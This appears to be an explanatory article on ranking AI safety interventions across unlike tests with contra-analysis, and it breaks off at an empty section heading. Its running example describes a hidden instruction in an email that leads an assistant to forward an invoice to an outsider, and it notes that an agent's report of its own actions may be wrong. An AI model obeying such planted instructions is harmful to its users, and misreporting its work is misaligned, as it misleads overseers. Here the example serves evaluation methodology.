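# Ranking AI safety interventions by relative effect size across unlike evaluations

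## Why safety interventions are ranked across unlike tests

An AI safety intervention is a change to an AI model, or to the software and people around it, meant to reduce the rate of some unwanted behaviour. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and filtering out harmful text before a user sees it. Researchers measure an intervention's effect by running a test with and without it, but different teams rarely run the same test. Contra-analysis is a method for ranking results from different tests. *Contra-Analysis* (Corliss, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for biomedical research, where researchers often have to weigh a mouse study of one treatment against a rabbit study of another. Nobody appears to have published an application of it to AI evaluations, so anyone who uses it there has to start from failure rates reported for other purposes.

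Funders want a ranking of safety interventions because they cannot fund everything. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a grant programme of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), named its first 60 grantees. It had received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and its total funding stood at £27 million. The programme first sifted applications by relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team, which is about all a funder can assess before the research is done. Once interventions have results, a funder would also like to know which works best.

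A developer deciding which safeguards to use for a model faces the same choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seventeen kinds of technical safeguard, from removing harmful training data to watermarking AI-generated images, and concludes that they differ in how effective they are and how well proven they are in the real world. Its summary table rates content filters "very effective" against accidental harm and misuse, and adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them) "effective". Neither rating comes with a number that would help a company with the budget for only one of the two.

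Running every candidate intervention on one common test would make the results easier to compare, but it costs money and requires access to models and filters that outsiders often lack. There is also no agreed protocol. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It mostly covers tests of what models can do, and leaves out tests of safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave, the two kinds that matter most here. Studies of different interventions therefore use different models, prompts and definitions of failure.

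### How a safety test produces a number

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output.

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads and answers email, and wants to know how often it obeys instructions that outsiders hide in messages, such as a request to forward an invoice to a strange address. The company picks a model, fixes its settings and writes 200 prompts, each a test email with a hidden instruction. It also needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model an inbox, a way to send mail and a loop in which to act. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and its scaffold together, so the company is testing the scaffold too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the same scaffold changed measured safety by different amounts in different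 models, and on some benchmarks in opposite directions.

The *attempt budget* is the number of tries the company allows before it counts an email as a success or a failure. Model outputs vary from run to run, so an assistant with ten chances to slip will slip on more emails than an assistant with one. The company allows one. The *grader* decides whether an output counts as a failure, and can be a person, another model or a few lines of code. The company uses code that checks whether the assistant sent a message to the outsider's address. The code doesn't use the assistant's own account of what it did, because that account may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

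The assistant obeys the hidden instruction in 60 of the 200 emails. Its *failure rate*, the share of test runs in which the grader records the unwanted behaviour, is 30 percent. The company then puts a filter in front of the assistant, runs the same 200 emails again and counts 24 failures, or 12 percent.

The runs without the filter are the *control arm*, and the runs with it are the *treated arm*. The failure rate in the control arm is the *baseline*. There are two ordinary ways to state what the filter did. The *absolute difference* is the treated rate minus the control rate, 12 − 30 = −18 percentage points. The *relative difference in means* divides that by the baseline:

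relative difference = (treated mean − control mean) / control mean = (12 − 30) / 30 = −0.60

The filter removed 60 percent of the failures. The word "means" fits because a failure rate is the average score when each failure counts as 1 and everything else counts as 0.

### What an interval adds

Another 200 emails of the same kind would have produced counts slightly different from 30 and 12. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the *estimate*, the number that a test returns, from the *estimand*, the exact quantity that the researcher is trying to learn. The baseline's estimand is the chance that the email assistant obeys a hidden instruction in the sort of email the company worries about, with that model, that scaffold and one attempt. Changing the number of attempts allowed changes the estimand, even if the report still calls it a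 "failure rate".

Bayesian statistics uses a probability distribution to describe uncertainty about an estimand. Analysts start with a *prior*, the distribution before the test, and update it with the data to get the *posterior*. A 95 percent *credible interval* is a range that contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible, the credible interval for the filter's relative difference is roughly −74 to −39 percent. Given the counts, the prior and the assumptions about how the counts arose, the true relative difference has a 95 percent probability of lying in that range.

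Many readers mistakenly think that a particular 95 percent *confidence interval* has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that the 95 percent describes the procedure. If researchers calculated such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95 percent of them would contain the true value on average. This frequency does not give the probability that one particular interval contains it. Confidence and credible intervals sometimes coincide numerically, for instance with normally distributed data and a suitable prior, but *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* shows that they can also differ markedly.

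Corliss and colleagues use credible intervals, partly because a confidence interval for a ratio can lack an endpoint when the control mean is close to zero. They also give every study the same uninformative prior, so that a study can't rank higher just because the people who ran it were optimistic. They then rank by the end of each interval nearest zero, so a big effect from a tiny sample gets little credit.

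These intervals account for random variation in which emails were sampled. They do not account for grading errors or for test emails that look nothing like real ones, and Chouldechova and colleagues regard such systematic errors as the larger problem in published comparisons. Adding more test emails of the same kind would narrow the intervals without correcting these errors.

### Why raw differences do not compare

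Biomedical research shows why the method divides by the baseline. Researchers who study atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, often measure total cholesterol in blood plasma. That value ranges from 60 to 3000 mg/dL across their animal models, and some laboratories report it in mmol/L instead. Three mouse experiments from the data that Corliss and colleagues compiled illustrate the problem. The last two columns show differences calculated from the reported means.

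| Intervention | Control mean | Treated mean | Raw difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the PAI-1 gene | 2503 mg/dL | 1984 mg/dL | −519 mg/dL | −21% |
| Palm vitamin E supplement | 300 mg/dL | 126 mg/dL | −174 mg/dL | −58% |
| Isoflavones in the diet | 4.78 mmol/L | 3.30 mmol/L | −1.48 mmol/L | −31% |

The gene deletion has by far the largest raw difference but the smallest effect relative to where the mice started. Converting the units does not help much, because the difference in baselines is the bigger problem. The isoflavones lowered cholesterol by 1.48 mmol/L, or about 57 mg/dL, which is the smallest raw reduction, but they removed a larger share of the cholesterol than the gene deletion did.

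AI evaluations differ in both their units and their baselines. One team reports a failure rate, while another reports an average harm score from 1 to 10. Even when every team reports percentages, the baselines differ. The email filter cut failures by 18 percentage points, which no intervention could do on a test where the untreated model fails 5 percent of the time.

Another way to put effects on a common scale is Cohen's d, which psychologists often use. It divides the difference in means by the spread of the individual measurements. Corliss and colleagues reject it because an effect in units of spread no longer has a real-world meaning. A manager can act on "sixty percent fewer failures" but usually not on "0.4 standard deviations."

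### Pooling results and setting them against each other

Contra-analysis ranks different interventions and lets readers check which ones exceed the minimum effect they think worth having. Corliss and colleagues call this competition between studies a "meritocracy". The main chart, a stack of intervals with one row per study, comes from meta-analysis, familiar from medical statistics, which treats studies of the same intervention as repeated experiments. Ten trials of one drug, for example, each give a noisy estimate of a single underlying effect, and pooling them gives a better one. Contra-analysis doesn't pool its results because each intervention has its own true effect.

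They go on to say that no statistical framework exists for this task, which slightly overstates the case, since network meta-analysis ranks different treatments by linking trials that share a comparator, such as a placebo. But it needs trials similar enough that the shared comparator means the same thing in each, and they aren't when one study uses rabbits and the next uses mice. It is harder to dispute their other point, that too many things differ between any two of these experiments for a model to adjust for all of them, and that people with budgets compare them anyway, usually by eye. Contra-analysis is an attempt to make those comparisons consistent. A follow-up, *Contra-Analysis for Determining Negligible Effect Size in Scientific Research* (Corliss, Wang and colleagues, 2023), presents it as a decision-making procedure rather than a formal statistical analysis, and it seems fair to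 judge it as one.

The original argument for ranking interventions by effect size is that a strong intervention is more flexible than a weak one, because a doctor can always lower the dose. This applies only partly to AI. A developer can loosen an overly strict filter, but it is much harder to turn down a change that training has spread through a whole model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that stronger safeguards may make a system less useful, and a ranking by failure rate doesn't measure that side effect.

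### The same phenomenon

The method requires all the studies to measure the same phenomenon. Almost everything else may vary, including the treatments, timepoints, experiment models and conditions.

The condition is harder to apply than it sounds. Corliss and colleagues' second case study covers seven interventions that increase the size of arterial plaques. Two increased it by around 1000 percent and the other five by 5 to 60 percent. The first two started from healthy animals with almost no plaque, and the others from animals that already had the disease, so one group shows how atherosclerosis begins and the other how it gets worse. All seven percentages measure the same variable and can be plotted on one axis, but in many situations a scientist would not compare them. Recognizing this takes knowledge of the field, because the percentages alone don't show that the starting points differed.

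It is easy to make the same mistake with AI evaluations, because a label like "harmful requests" covers many kinds of request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If one intervention makes a model refuse that request and another stops it from helping with a phishing site, both could be reported as reductions in harmful compliance.

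Chouldechova and colleagues also set stricter conditions for comparing two rates. The estimands must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the numbers must be valid measurements of those estimands. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a comparison everyone would dismiss. But contra-analysis allows timepoints, among other things, to differ, so the two positions seem to conflict.

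They conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different mismatches. In the bad trial, the mismatch is between the treated patients and their own controls, which makes the effect meaningless. In contra-analysis, each treatment is compared with its own control group, followed for the same length of time, and the mismatch is between the effects of different treatments. This fault is milder but can still mislead, since a drug that merely delays death will look better at two years than at three. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep graders and scoring rules the same in every comparison but lets prompts and settings vary with the goal. A ranking assembled from published studies breaks even that rule, because each study uses its own grader.

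Whether this matters depends on what the division by the baseline can absorb. Go back to the email assistant. Suppose a second team adds 200 messages with hidden instructions so clumsy that the assistant never obeys them, filter or no filter. The failures stay at 60 and 24, now out of 400, so the rates halve to 15 and 6 percent and the absolute difference halves with them. The relative difference is still −60 percent. Now suppose that the team instead adds 40 faulty messages that the grader counts as failures whatever the assistant does. The failures become 100 and 64 out of 240, and the relative difference shrinks to −36 percent, although the filter is the same filter. In symbols, with C failures in the control arm and T in a treated arm of the same size, a factor k that multiplies both drops out, while a constant a that adds to both does not:

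(kT − kC) / kC = (T − C) / C

((T + a) − (C + a)) / (C + a) = (T − C) / (C + a)

Real tests rarely differ in such simple ways. They can differ in models, prompts, number of attempts, scaffolds and what their graders miss, often all at once. Which of these differences cancel when we divide each effect by its own baseline?

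## Computing a credible interval for a relative difference in means

Dividing by the baseline puts unlike tests on one scale, but the baseline is itself an estimate. A control mean from nine mice or 200 emails will be a little too high or too low, and dividing by it carries that error into the relative difference. It helps to know how uncertain the relative difference is within one test before asking what cancels between tests.

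Corliss and colleagues compute the credible interval from the mean, standard deviation and sample size of each study's control and treated groups. They copied the means and standard deviations from published papers or estimated them from the papers' charts.

### The model and its prior

Call the control measurements X and the treated measurements Y. The model assumes that all of them are independent and that each group follows its own normal distribution:

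X ~ Normal(μX, σX²)

Y ~ Normal(μY, σY²)

Here μX and μY are the true means, the averages we would get from measuring an unlimited number of animals, and σX² and σY² are the true variances. We want to estimate the relative difference in means, (μY − μX) / μX. The model lets the variances differ because a treatment can change the spread of a measurement as well as its average. Comparing two normal means with unequal variances is known as the Behrens–Fisher problem. The posterior for the relative difference has no closed form, so the method ends with a simulation.

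The prior is

p(μX, μY, σX², σY²) ∝ 1 / (σX² σY²)

The means do not appear on the right-hand side, so the prior gives all their values equal weight, including negative ones. For the variances, the prior is uniform on a log scale, so a variance between 1 and 10 gets as much weight as one between 10 and 100.

Corliss and colleagues don't use informative priors because they want to summarize the data alone, and because the strength of a prior can change the result considerably. These are good reasons not to give each study its own prior, but not reasons to avoid giving all the studies the same informative prior, such as one that allows only positive means.

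If the control variance were known, the posterior for the control mean would be normal, centred on the sample mean, with variance σX²/m for m animals. The variance is not known, so the calculation averages over its plausible values. Corliss, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Least Difference in Means*, write out the result. With x̄ and ȳ for the sample means, sX and sY for the sample standard deviations, and n treated animals:

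μX ~ Student's t with m − 1 degrees of freedom, centre x̄, scale sX/√m

μY ~ Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centre ȳ, scale sY/√n

The scale of the Student's t distribution is the standard error. The distribution looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, and the tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. A small study therefore gives a wider credible interval, both because its standard error is larger and because its tails are heavier.

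### Study 17, draw by draw

Row 17 of the cholesterol table is a mouse experiment from 2000 that compared two plasmids (small rings of DNA). The nine control mice averaged 642 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 63. The ten treated mice averaged 283 with a standard deviation of 69. The relative difference is (283 − 642) / 642, or −56 percent.

The standard errors are 63/√9 = 21 for the control mean and 69/√10 = 21.8 for the treated mean. A computer now draws a random value from each t distribution, multiplies it by the standard error, adds the sample mean and computes the relative difference. Three such draws might look like this:

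| Control t value | Control mean | Treated t value | Treated mean | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 658.8 | −0.5 | 272.1 | −58.7% |
| −1.2 | 616.8 | +1.0 | 304.8 | −50.6% |
| +0.1 | 644.1 | −1.7 | 245.9 | −61.8% |

This is a *Monte Carlo* calculation, which uses many random draws instead of a formula. After thousands of draws, the computer sorts the relative differences and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. For study 17, the interval runs from about −64 to −47 percent. With 10,000 draws, the endpoints vary by only one or two tenths of a percentage point between runs, so the simulation adds almost no uncertainty.

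The choice of cutoff matters more. *The Least Difference in Means* cuts off 5 percent at each end instead of 2.5 percent, which would give an interval of −63 to −49 percent for the same mice. Anyone who combines published intervals has to check that the intervals use the same cutoff.

One shortcut is to treat the control mean as exact and divide everything by it. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it. It does little harm in study 17, where the control mean is precise and the interval becomes −64 to −48 percent. The control mean is less precise in the palm vitamin E study, whose control mice averaged 300 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 97. There the full calculation gives an interval of about −68 to −45 percent, and the shortcut narrows it to −66 to −50. Because the ranking uses the end of the interval nearest zero, study 17 ranks above vitamin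 E under the full calculation and below it under the shortcut.

### Studies with several treatments

The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one difference will look large by chance. To account for this, Corliss and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction within each study, dividing the 5 percent outside the interval by the number of comparisons in that study. They cite earlier work that applied the same correction to credible intervals.

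In the table's rabbit experiment with atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, eight control rabbits averaged 1335 mg/dL and eight treated rabbits averaged 934, which is 30 percent lower. Because the study involved twelve comparisons, the probability left outside the interval falls from 5 percent to 0.05/12, or 0.42 percent, so the interval runs from the 0.21st to the 99.79th percentile. The interval is about −47 to −9 percent without this correction and about −57 to +8 percent with it, so the corrected interval includes zero.

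That is a harsh outcome for a statin, a class of drug that Corliss and colleagues treat as the gold standard. It also makes a result depend on what else the laboratory tested. The same sixteen rabbits would have kept the narrower interval in a study with only two groups. The method doesn't correct for the number of studies in the chart, although picking the best of a few dozen rows carries the same risk of a lucky result. Corliss and colleagues suggest that future work could try less conservative corrections than Bonferroni's.

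The published ranking doesn't seem to include the correction. It places an experiment that silenced the gene Angptl3 (six comparisons) above the isoflavone diet (four comparisons). Without the correction, the interval ends nearest zero are about −22 percent for the gene experiment and −19 percent for the diet, which fits the published order. With the correction, they are about −13 and −15 percent, which puts the diet above the gene experiment.

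### Fieller's method

The standard confidence interval for a ratio comes from a method that the statistician Fieller published in 1940. It amounts to testing every possible ratio in turn. Let ρ be a candidate for μY/μX, so that the relative difference is ρ − 1. If ρ is the true ratio, then ȳ − ρx̄ has a true mean of zero, and the observed value should not be far from it. Dividing by the standard error gives

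T = (ȳ − ρx̄) / √(SEY² + ρ² SEX²)

where SEX and SEY are the standard errors of the two means. The confidence set contains every ρ for which T lies between −t and +t, where t is the usual cut-off from Student's distribution, roughly 2 in large samples. Franz mostly discusses paired measurements, which add a covariance term to the formula, but the method also works for two independent groups of unequal size, as *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) points out. For study 17 its end points fall within about a percentage point of the credible interval.

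The condition on T is a quadratic inequality in ρ. If the control mean differs significantly from zero, the solution is a bounded interval. Otherwise the solution is unbounded and excludes either a bounded range of ratios or none.

Franz shows why geometrically, by plotting the two means as a point, with the control mean on the horizontal axis and the treated mean on the vertical axis. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty in the means, and the confidence set contains the slopes of all the lines from the origin that touch or cross the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical, with infinite slope.

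Corliss and colleagues decided against confidence intervals because an end point can be missing. A credible interval taken from Monte Carlo draws always has both end points, because the sorted draws always have a 2.5th and a 97.5th percentile.

Franz describes a result that makes always getting a bounded interval look less like an advantage. The Gleser–Hwang theorem shows that if the true denominator can be close to zero, any method that never returns an unbounded interval for a ratio can miss its intended confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. When the data are consistent with a control mean of almost zero, they are also consistent with an enormous ratio, so an interval that is always bounded will sometimes end before it reaches the true ratio.

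The theorem means that nobody should expect these intervals to contain the true value 95 percent of the time when control means are small. This does not refute credible intervals, which don't guarantee a success rate over repeated experiments. In their 2023 follow-up, Corliss and colleagues say that the statistical properties of their scores still need to be characterized, and their code repository contains unfinished frequentist alternatives.

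### When the control mean is near zero

Suppose the control mean is 10 with a standard error of 10, and the treated mean is 5 with a standard error of 1. Under a normal posterior, about 16 percent of the draws for the control mean are negative. (With nine animals and a t distribution it would be 17 percent.) Take a draw of −5 for the control mean and 5 for the treated mean:

(5 − (−5)) / (−5) = −2

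This is a reduction of 200 percent, but a quantity that has to stay above zero can't fall by more than 100 percent. Draws close to zero give even more extreme results. A control mean of 0.1 gives an increase of 4,900 percent, and one of −0.1 gives a decrease of 5,100 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about −560 to +410 percent. Both end points exist, but the lower one is an impossible reduction.

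Corliss and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that both true means are positive, and they call percent change "nonsensical" for measurements of mixed sign. But their prior gives negative means as much weight as positive ones, and the published formulas do not remove the negative draws. This makes no difference in study 17, because the control mean is about 30 standard errors above zero.

It does make a difference in row 20 of their second table, which covers the size of arterial plaques. Four mice on ordinary chow had an average plaque area of 11,904 square micrometres, with a standard deviation of 8,874. Four mice on a high-fat diet averaged 859,127, 72 times as much. The control mean is only 2.7 standard errors above zero, and with three degrees of freedom nearly 4 percent of its draws are negative. That is more than the 2.5 percent the interval cuts off at the lower end, so the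 lower end point is an impossible value. Even without the correction for the study's fifteen comparisons, the interval runs from roughly −13,000 to +34,000 percent.

A study gets no credit in the ranking if its interval contains zero. That would explain why Corliss and colleagues don't include this study in the two 1000 percent increases they single out, even though its ratio is the largest in the table.

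Fieller's method handles the same mice better. With three degrees of freedom, the set is unbounded and excludes all ratios between about −383 and 28. Since a ratio of two plaque areas cannot be negative, the remaining ratios correspond to an increase of at least 2,700 percent, with no upper limit. This is a sensible reading of the data. The diet had a huge effect, but nobody can say how huge because healthy mice have almost no plaque. A ranking that uses only the end nearest zero would not need the upper limit.

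Both methods run into trouble when the control mean does not differ significantly from zero in a t test at the 5 percent level. With the same degrees of freedom, this happens exactly when at least 2.5 percent of the posterior draws for the control mean are negative. Fieller's set then becomes unbounded, which is hard to overlook, but the Monte Carlo calculation still returns two ordinary-looking numbers.

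The simplest fix is to build the authors' assumption into the prior by giving zero weight to negative means, while still using the same prior for every study. This amounts to discarding every draw in which either mean is negative. For the high-fat diet, the interval then becomes roughly +2,700 to +35,000 percent.

This removes the impossible signs, but a control mean just above zero can still produce an enormous ratio. The upper end of the interval for the high-fat diet depends almost entirely on how much probability the model puts on control means near zero, where a normal model is unreliable. It implies that about 9 percent of mice on ordinary chow have a negative area of plaque. A model for yes/no outcomes never draws a negative failure rate, but dividing by a small baseline can still produce an enormous ratio.

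Franz's rule of thumb is that the simpler approximations to Fieller's method are safe when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its mean. That rule is too lenient for the Monte Carlo interval in very small samples. With four animals, 2.9 percent of the draws are still negative when the control mean is exactly three standard errors above zero. It is safer to count the negative draws and compare their share with the share that the interval cuts off.

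Leaving out every study that fails such a check can lower the confidence level of the intervals that remain. The 95 percent coverage of Fieller's method includes unbounded sets, which nearly always contain the true ratio. Franz warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is bounded, the confidence level of the reported intervals can be arbitrarily low. A chart that omits studies with tiny baselines should at least list them.

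### A precedent in software testing

Computer scientists have already used intervals for ratios of means to compare the speed of programs. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (Kalibera and Jones, 2020) constructs them with either Fieller's method or the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the measured data and computes the ratio each time. Researchers can then report a result as "5.5 percent faster, plus or minus 2.5", and a reader who only cares about differences above 3 percent can check it against that threshold, as in contra-analysis.

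Kalibera and Jones surveyed 122 papers on programming languages and computer systems from 2011. Of these, 65 reported a ratio of run times, but only three gave any uncertainty for it, and one of those was by Kalibera and Jones. The other two appear to have used the shortcut of treating the old system's mean as exact.

Their worked example also shows how much the interval can depend on contra-analysis's assumption that measurements are independent. They compile each of two systems three times, run each compiled program twice and take two measurements per run, for a total of twelve measurements per system. The run time averages 10.5 for the old system and 6.5 for the new one, a ratio of 0.62. Treating the twelve measurements as independent would give a 95 percent interval of about 0.4 to 0.9, a clear improvement. But measurements from the same compiled program tend to be similar, so Kalibera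 and Jones base the interval on each system's three program averages instead. It then runs from 0.1 to 1.7, which includes anything from a 90 percent reduction in run time to a 70 percent increase.

The formulas for μX and μY cannot detect this, because they take the sample size as given and treat every measurement as independent. A safety test that makes ten attempts at each of 20 prompts produces 200 results, but entering 200 as the sample size would be the same mistake.

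## Scoring interventions by the end of the interval nearest zero

Intervals are hard to rank by eye, because both their position and their width matter. Contra-analysis avoids this by ranking on the end nearest zero, which Corliss and colleagues label Ls%, for "least percent". It can be called the *least bound*:

least bound = the smallest |z| among all values z in the interval

An intervention's least bound is the size of the effect at the end of the interval nearest zero, or zero if the interval contains zero. The email filter's interval ran from about −74 to −39 percent, so its least bound is 39 percent. This is a cautious estimate of the filter's effect, since a smaller effect would fit the data poorly.

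The same number can be used to test whether an intervention meets a threshold. Suppose a manager thinks a filter is worth installing only if it removes at least a quarter of the failures. The filter passes if its whole interval lies below −25 percent, which for a reduction means that its least bound exceeds 25 percent. A manager who wants 50 percent can reject the filter from the same chart without recalculating anything. Corliss and colleagues see this as a main advantage over p-values for a fixed threshold, which have to be recalculated whenever the threshold changes. They also keep reductions and increases on separate charts, because a treatment that lowers blood pressure and one that raises it have different uses.

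Some statisticians object to testing with credible intervals, because the interval estimates the size of an effect on the assumption that there is one. Corliss and colleagues reply that nobody has ever shown a real effect to be exactly zero, so the useful question is whether it is big enough. Their premise is less obvious for software, since a filter that never fires on any test input has an effect of exactly zero on that test. But the statisticians' objection matters little in practice, because the threshold has to be above zero anyway.

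The score also depends on the cutoff. In *The Least Difference in Means*, Corliss and colleagues use one-tailed bounds, which leave 5 percent beyond the end nearest zero instead of 2.5. With those bounds, the email filter's score would rise from 39 to a little over 42 percent. A chart that mixes the two versions favours the studies scored with one tail.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A least bound of zero does not mean that an intervention does nothing. The study may simply have been too small to tell. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need a limit on how large it could be, and Corliss, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The Most Difference in Means*, supply one. Their *most bound* ignores the direction of the effect. It is the value c for which the relative difference r has a 95 percent probability of lying between −c and +c:

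P(−c < r < c) = 0.95

An effect counts as negligible if the end of its interval farthest from zero is below a threshold chosen for that purpose. For the email filter, that end is about 72 percent, so its effect is not negligible by any reasonable threshold.

Two mouse experiments from the cholesterol data show why the observed difference is not enough to judge whether an effect is small. In one, six mice with an altered gene averaged 965 mg/dL against 969 in six controls, a difference of −0.4 percent. In the other, 47 mice missing one copy of the ApoE gene averaged 88 mg/dL against 86 in 46 controls, a difference of +2.3 percent. The second experiment is better evidence of a small effect, despite its larger observed difference, because its most bound is about 14 percent even after the correction for its three comparisons, compared with about 26 percent for the first.

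Developers could use the end of the interval farthest from zero to check for side effects. A company might want to show that its email filter hardly changes how often the assistant completes ordinary tasks. Finding no significant difference would not show that.

This problem has already arisen in *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much rewording AI graders' instructions changes their verdicts. It treats changes of less than 0.02 in its score as too small to matter. An earlier version with three graders from one vendor reported no effect on judgements of factuality. With 24 graders, only four results fell within 0.02 of zero. For judgements of relevance, nine of 24 results fell within that range, but 13 of the 24 came from samples too small to detect an effect of the size they reported.

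### The cholesterol chart

Corliss and colleagues demonstrate the method on 35 results for total plasma cholesterol, mostly from mice. They set the threshold for a meaningful reduction at −10 percent, which they take as a conservative estimate for low doses of statins. In clinical results, statins reduce cholesterol by 27 to 60 percent, though those figures refer to one type of cholesterol. They add that −10 percent roughly separates the studies that found no effect from those that found one.

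Seven interventions pass. The table lists them with the chart's two statin experiments. It gives the interval ends nearest zero, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, before and after correcting for multiple comparisons within a study.

| Intervention | Control / treated | Observed difference | Least bound, uncorrected | Least bound, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasmid (study 17) | 9 / 10 mice | −56% | 47% | 47% |
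| Palm vitamin E (18) | 13 / 14 mice | −58% | 45% | 45% |
| PCSK9 antibody (16) | 12 / 10 mice | −45% | 26% | 26% |
| Silencing of Angptl3 (15) | 5 / 5 mice | −36% | 22% | 13% |
| Isoflavone diet (13) | 20 / 20 mice | −31% | 19% | 15% |
| Deletion of the reelin gene (11) | 15 / 16 mice | −29% | 13% | 13% |
| Deletion of the PAI-1 gene (10) | 11 / 13 mice | −21% | 12% | 12% |
| Atorvastatin (12) | 8 / 8 rabbits | −30% | 9% | 0% |
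| Atorvastatin (14) | 5 / 5 patients | −33% | 0% | 0% |

The highest of the seven scores is about four times the lowest, and Corliss and colleagues give this as a reason to rank interventions after testing them against the threshold. The choice of threshold matters too. In *The Least Difference in Means*, they suggest 20 percent for the same question, which only three of the seven corrected scores exceed.

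Studies 13 and 14 found similar reductions in cholesterol, but the score favors the more precise estimate. The isoflavone diet, which lowered cholesterol by 31 percent with 20 mice per arm, passes, while atorvastatin, which lowered it by 33 percent with five patients per arm, scores zero. Cholesterol varied widely among the patients on the drug, with a standard deviation of 64 mg/dL around a mean of 135, so the corrected interval runs from about −100 to +44 percent. It would include zero even without the correction.

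Corliss and colleagues want this behaviour. They single out study 14 as a result whose observed effect would earn a high rank even though the data allow much smaller effects. The score is reasonable evidence about that one experiment, but it is odd advice about what to do next, because ranking by score alone would put a plasmid tested in mice ahead of one of the best-established drugs in medicine. Atorvastatin is a statin, the class of drug that supplied the threshold, and study 14 is the only experiment on humans among the 35. Corliss and colleagues say that a good threshold should ideally let highly regarded positive studies pass and that results in humans deserve extra weight, yet neither statin experiment in their chart passes.

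Study 14 also shows how sensitive a score can be to errors in its inputs. The data table in *The Least Difference in Means* lists the study's standard deviations as 12.6 and 28.7 mg/dL, while the later paper lists 28.2 and 64.2. The later values are larger by a factor of √5, and there were five patients per arm, so the earlier table probably lists standard errors by mistake. With the smaller values and one-tailed bounds, the drug would score about 7 percent instead of zero. Anyone who copies error bars from published charts of AI results can make the same mistake, because the bars often aren't labeled as standard deviations or standard errors.

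Corliss and colleagues ask scientists to justify their threshold openly, but they don't prescribe a procedure for choosing it, and they encourage people to look at the chart while choosing. That makes it easy to set the threshold just below a favourite result. *JudgeSense* at least states that its threshold of 0.02 was chosen after the first grader's results. A company comparing safeguards could do better by writing down, before it looks at any scores, the smallest reduction it would pay for.

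### The plaque chart

The second case study uses the size of arterial plaques. With a threshold of −20 percent, four interventions pass: an isoflavone diet in mice, an antibody in mice, and atorvastatin and probucol in rabbits. Probucol lowered cholesterol by only 2 percent in the first chart, but it shrank plaques by 91 percent in the same rabbit study. So a ranking on one measured variable can be a poor guide to the ranking on another, even when both concern the same disease.

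Two of the most dramatic results in the chart are increases of around 1000 percent. In the underlying data, average plaque area rose from 0.039 to 0.86 square millimetres in one study and from 0.296 to 8.33 in the other, which is about 2,100 and 2,700 percent. The 1000 percent figure evidently refers to the least bounds, which are roughly 900 and 1,200 percent without the correction for multiple comparisons. With the correction and the published formulas, both intervals contain zero, so both results would score zero. This happens because the control means are so small, or the samples so few, that too many posterior draws have a negative plaque area.

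Excluding negative areas, as the authors' assumptions require, brings both scores back to several hundred percent, but these healthy animals still aren't comparable with those that already had plaques. Corliss and colleagues noticed that difference by checking the control means in a supplementary table, because the chart is only required to list the intervention and its source study. A chart of AI safety interventions should print the baseline next to every score, so that readers can see when two studies started at very different levels.

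### What the simulations tested

Corliss and colleagues tested the least bound on simulated data, where the right answer is known. They created pairs of experiments and asked which experiment in each pair had the higher "effect strength". Each main test used 1,000 pairs of simulated populations and drew 100 samples from each. They compared the least bound with about a dozen other statistics, including the plain difference in means, Cohen's d, several kinds of p-value and the Bayes factor.

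In the tests of relative effects, an experiment counted as stronger if it had a larger relative difference, less variation relative to the control mean, more degrees of freedom (in effect, a larger sample), or a less demanding significance level. Some tests changed one of these four criteria at a time, as far as the mathematics allowed. Others varied all four together, because real experiments differ in several ways at once. The relative least bound was the only candidate that did better than chance in all of these tests.

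The simulations confirm that the least bound responds to the four things its designers wanted it to respond to, but they don't show that ranking by it leads people to choose better treatments. If two treatments both halve the failure rate, one tested on 6 subjects per arm and the other on 40, a funder who wants the better treatment should call this a tie. The simulation instead counts the treatment with 40 subjects as stronger, and marks a statistic wrong if it ranks them otherwise. The least bound can pick the larger study because it penalizes small samples. The plain relative difference ignores sample size, so it cannot do this reliably.

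The simulations also left out the differences that make AI evaluations hard to compare. Every simulated experiment measured its outcome directly, with independent, normally distributed values. None had a grader that missed half the failures, or a set of prompts that one intervention happened to suit. The simulations test how a statistic handles random sampling error, so a statistic could pass all of them and still rank interventions by how lenient their graders were. *The Most Difference in Means* tests the most bound in the same way and has the same limitation.

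No peer-reviewed version of the scoring method appears to have come out since 2023, and no independent group seems to have used or criticised it in print. *MAD-FC* (Corliss, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a related peer-reviewed paper from the same team, proposes a chart axis on which a halving sits as far from "no change" as a doubling. This solves a drawing problem that the contra-analysis paper had left open, but it does not address how to score or rank a study.

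### Buying rank with more runs

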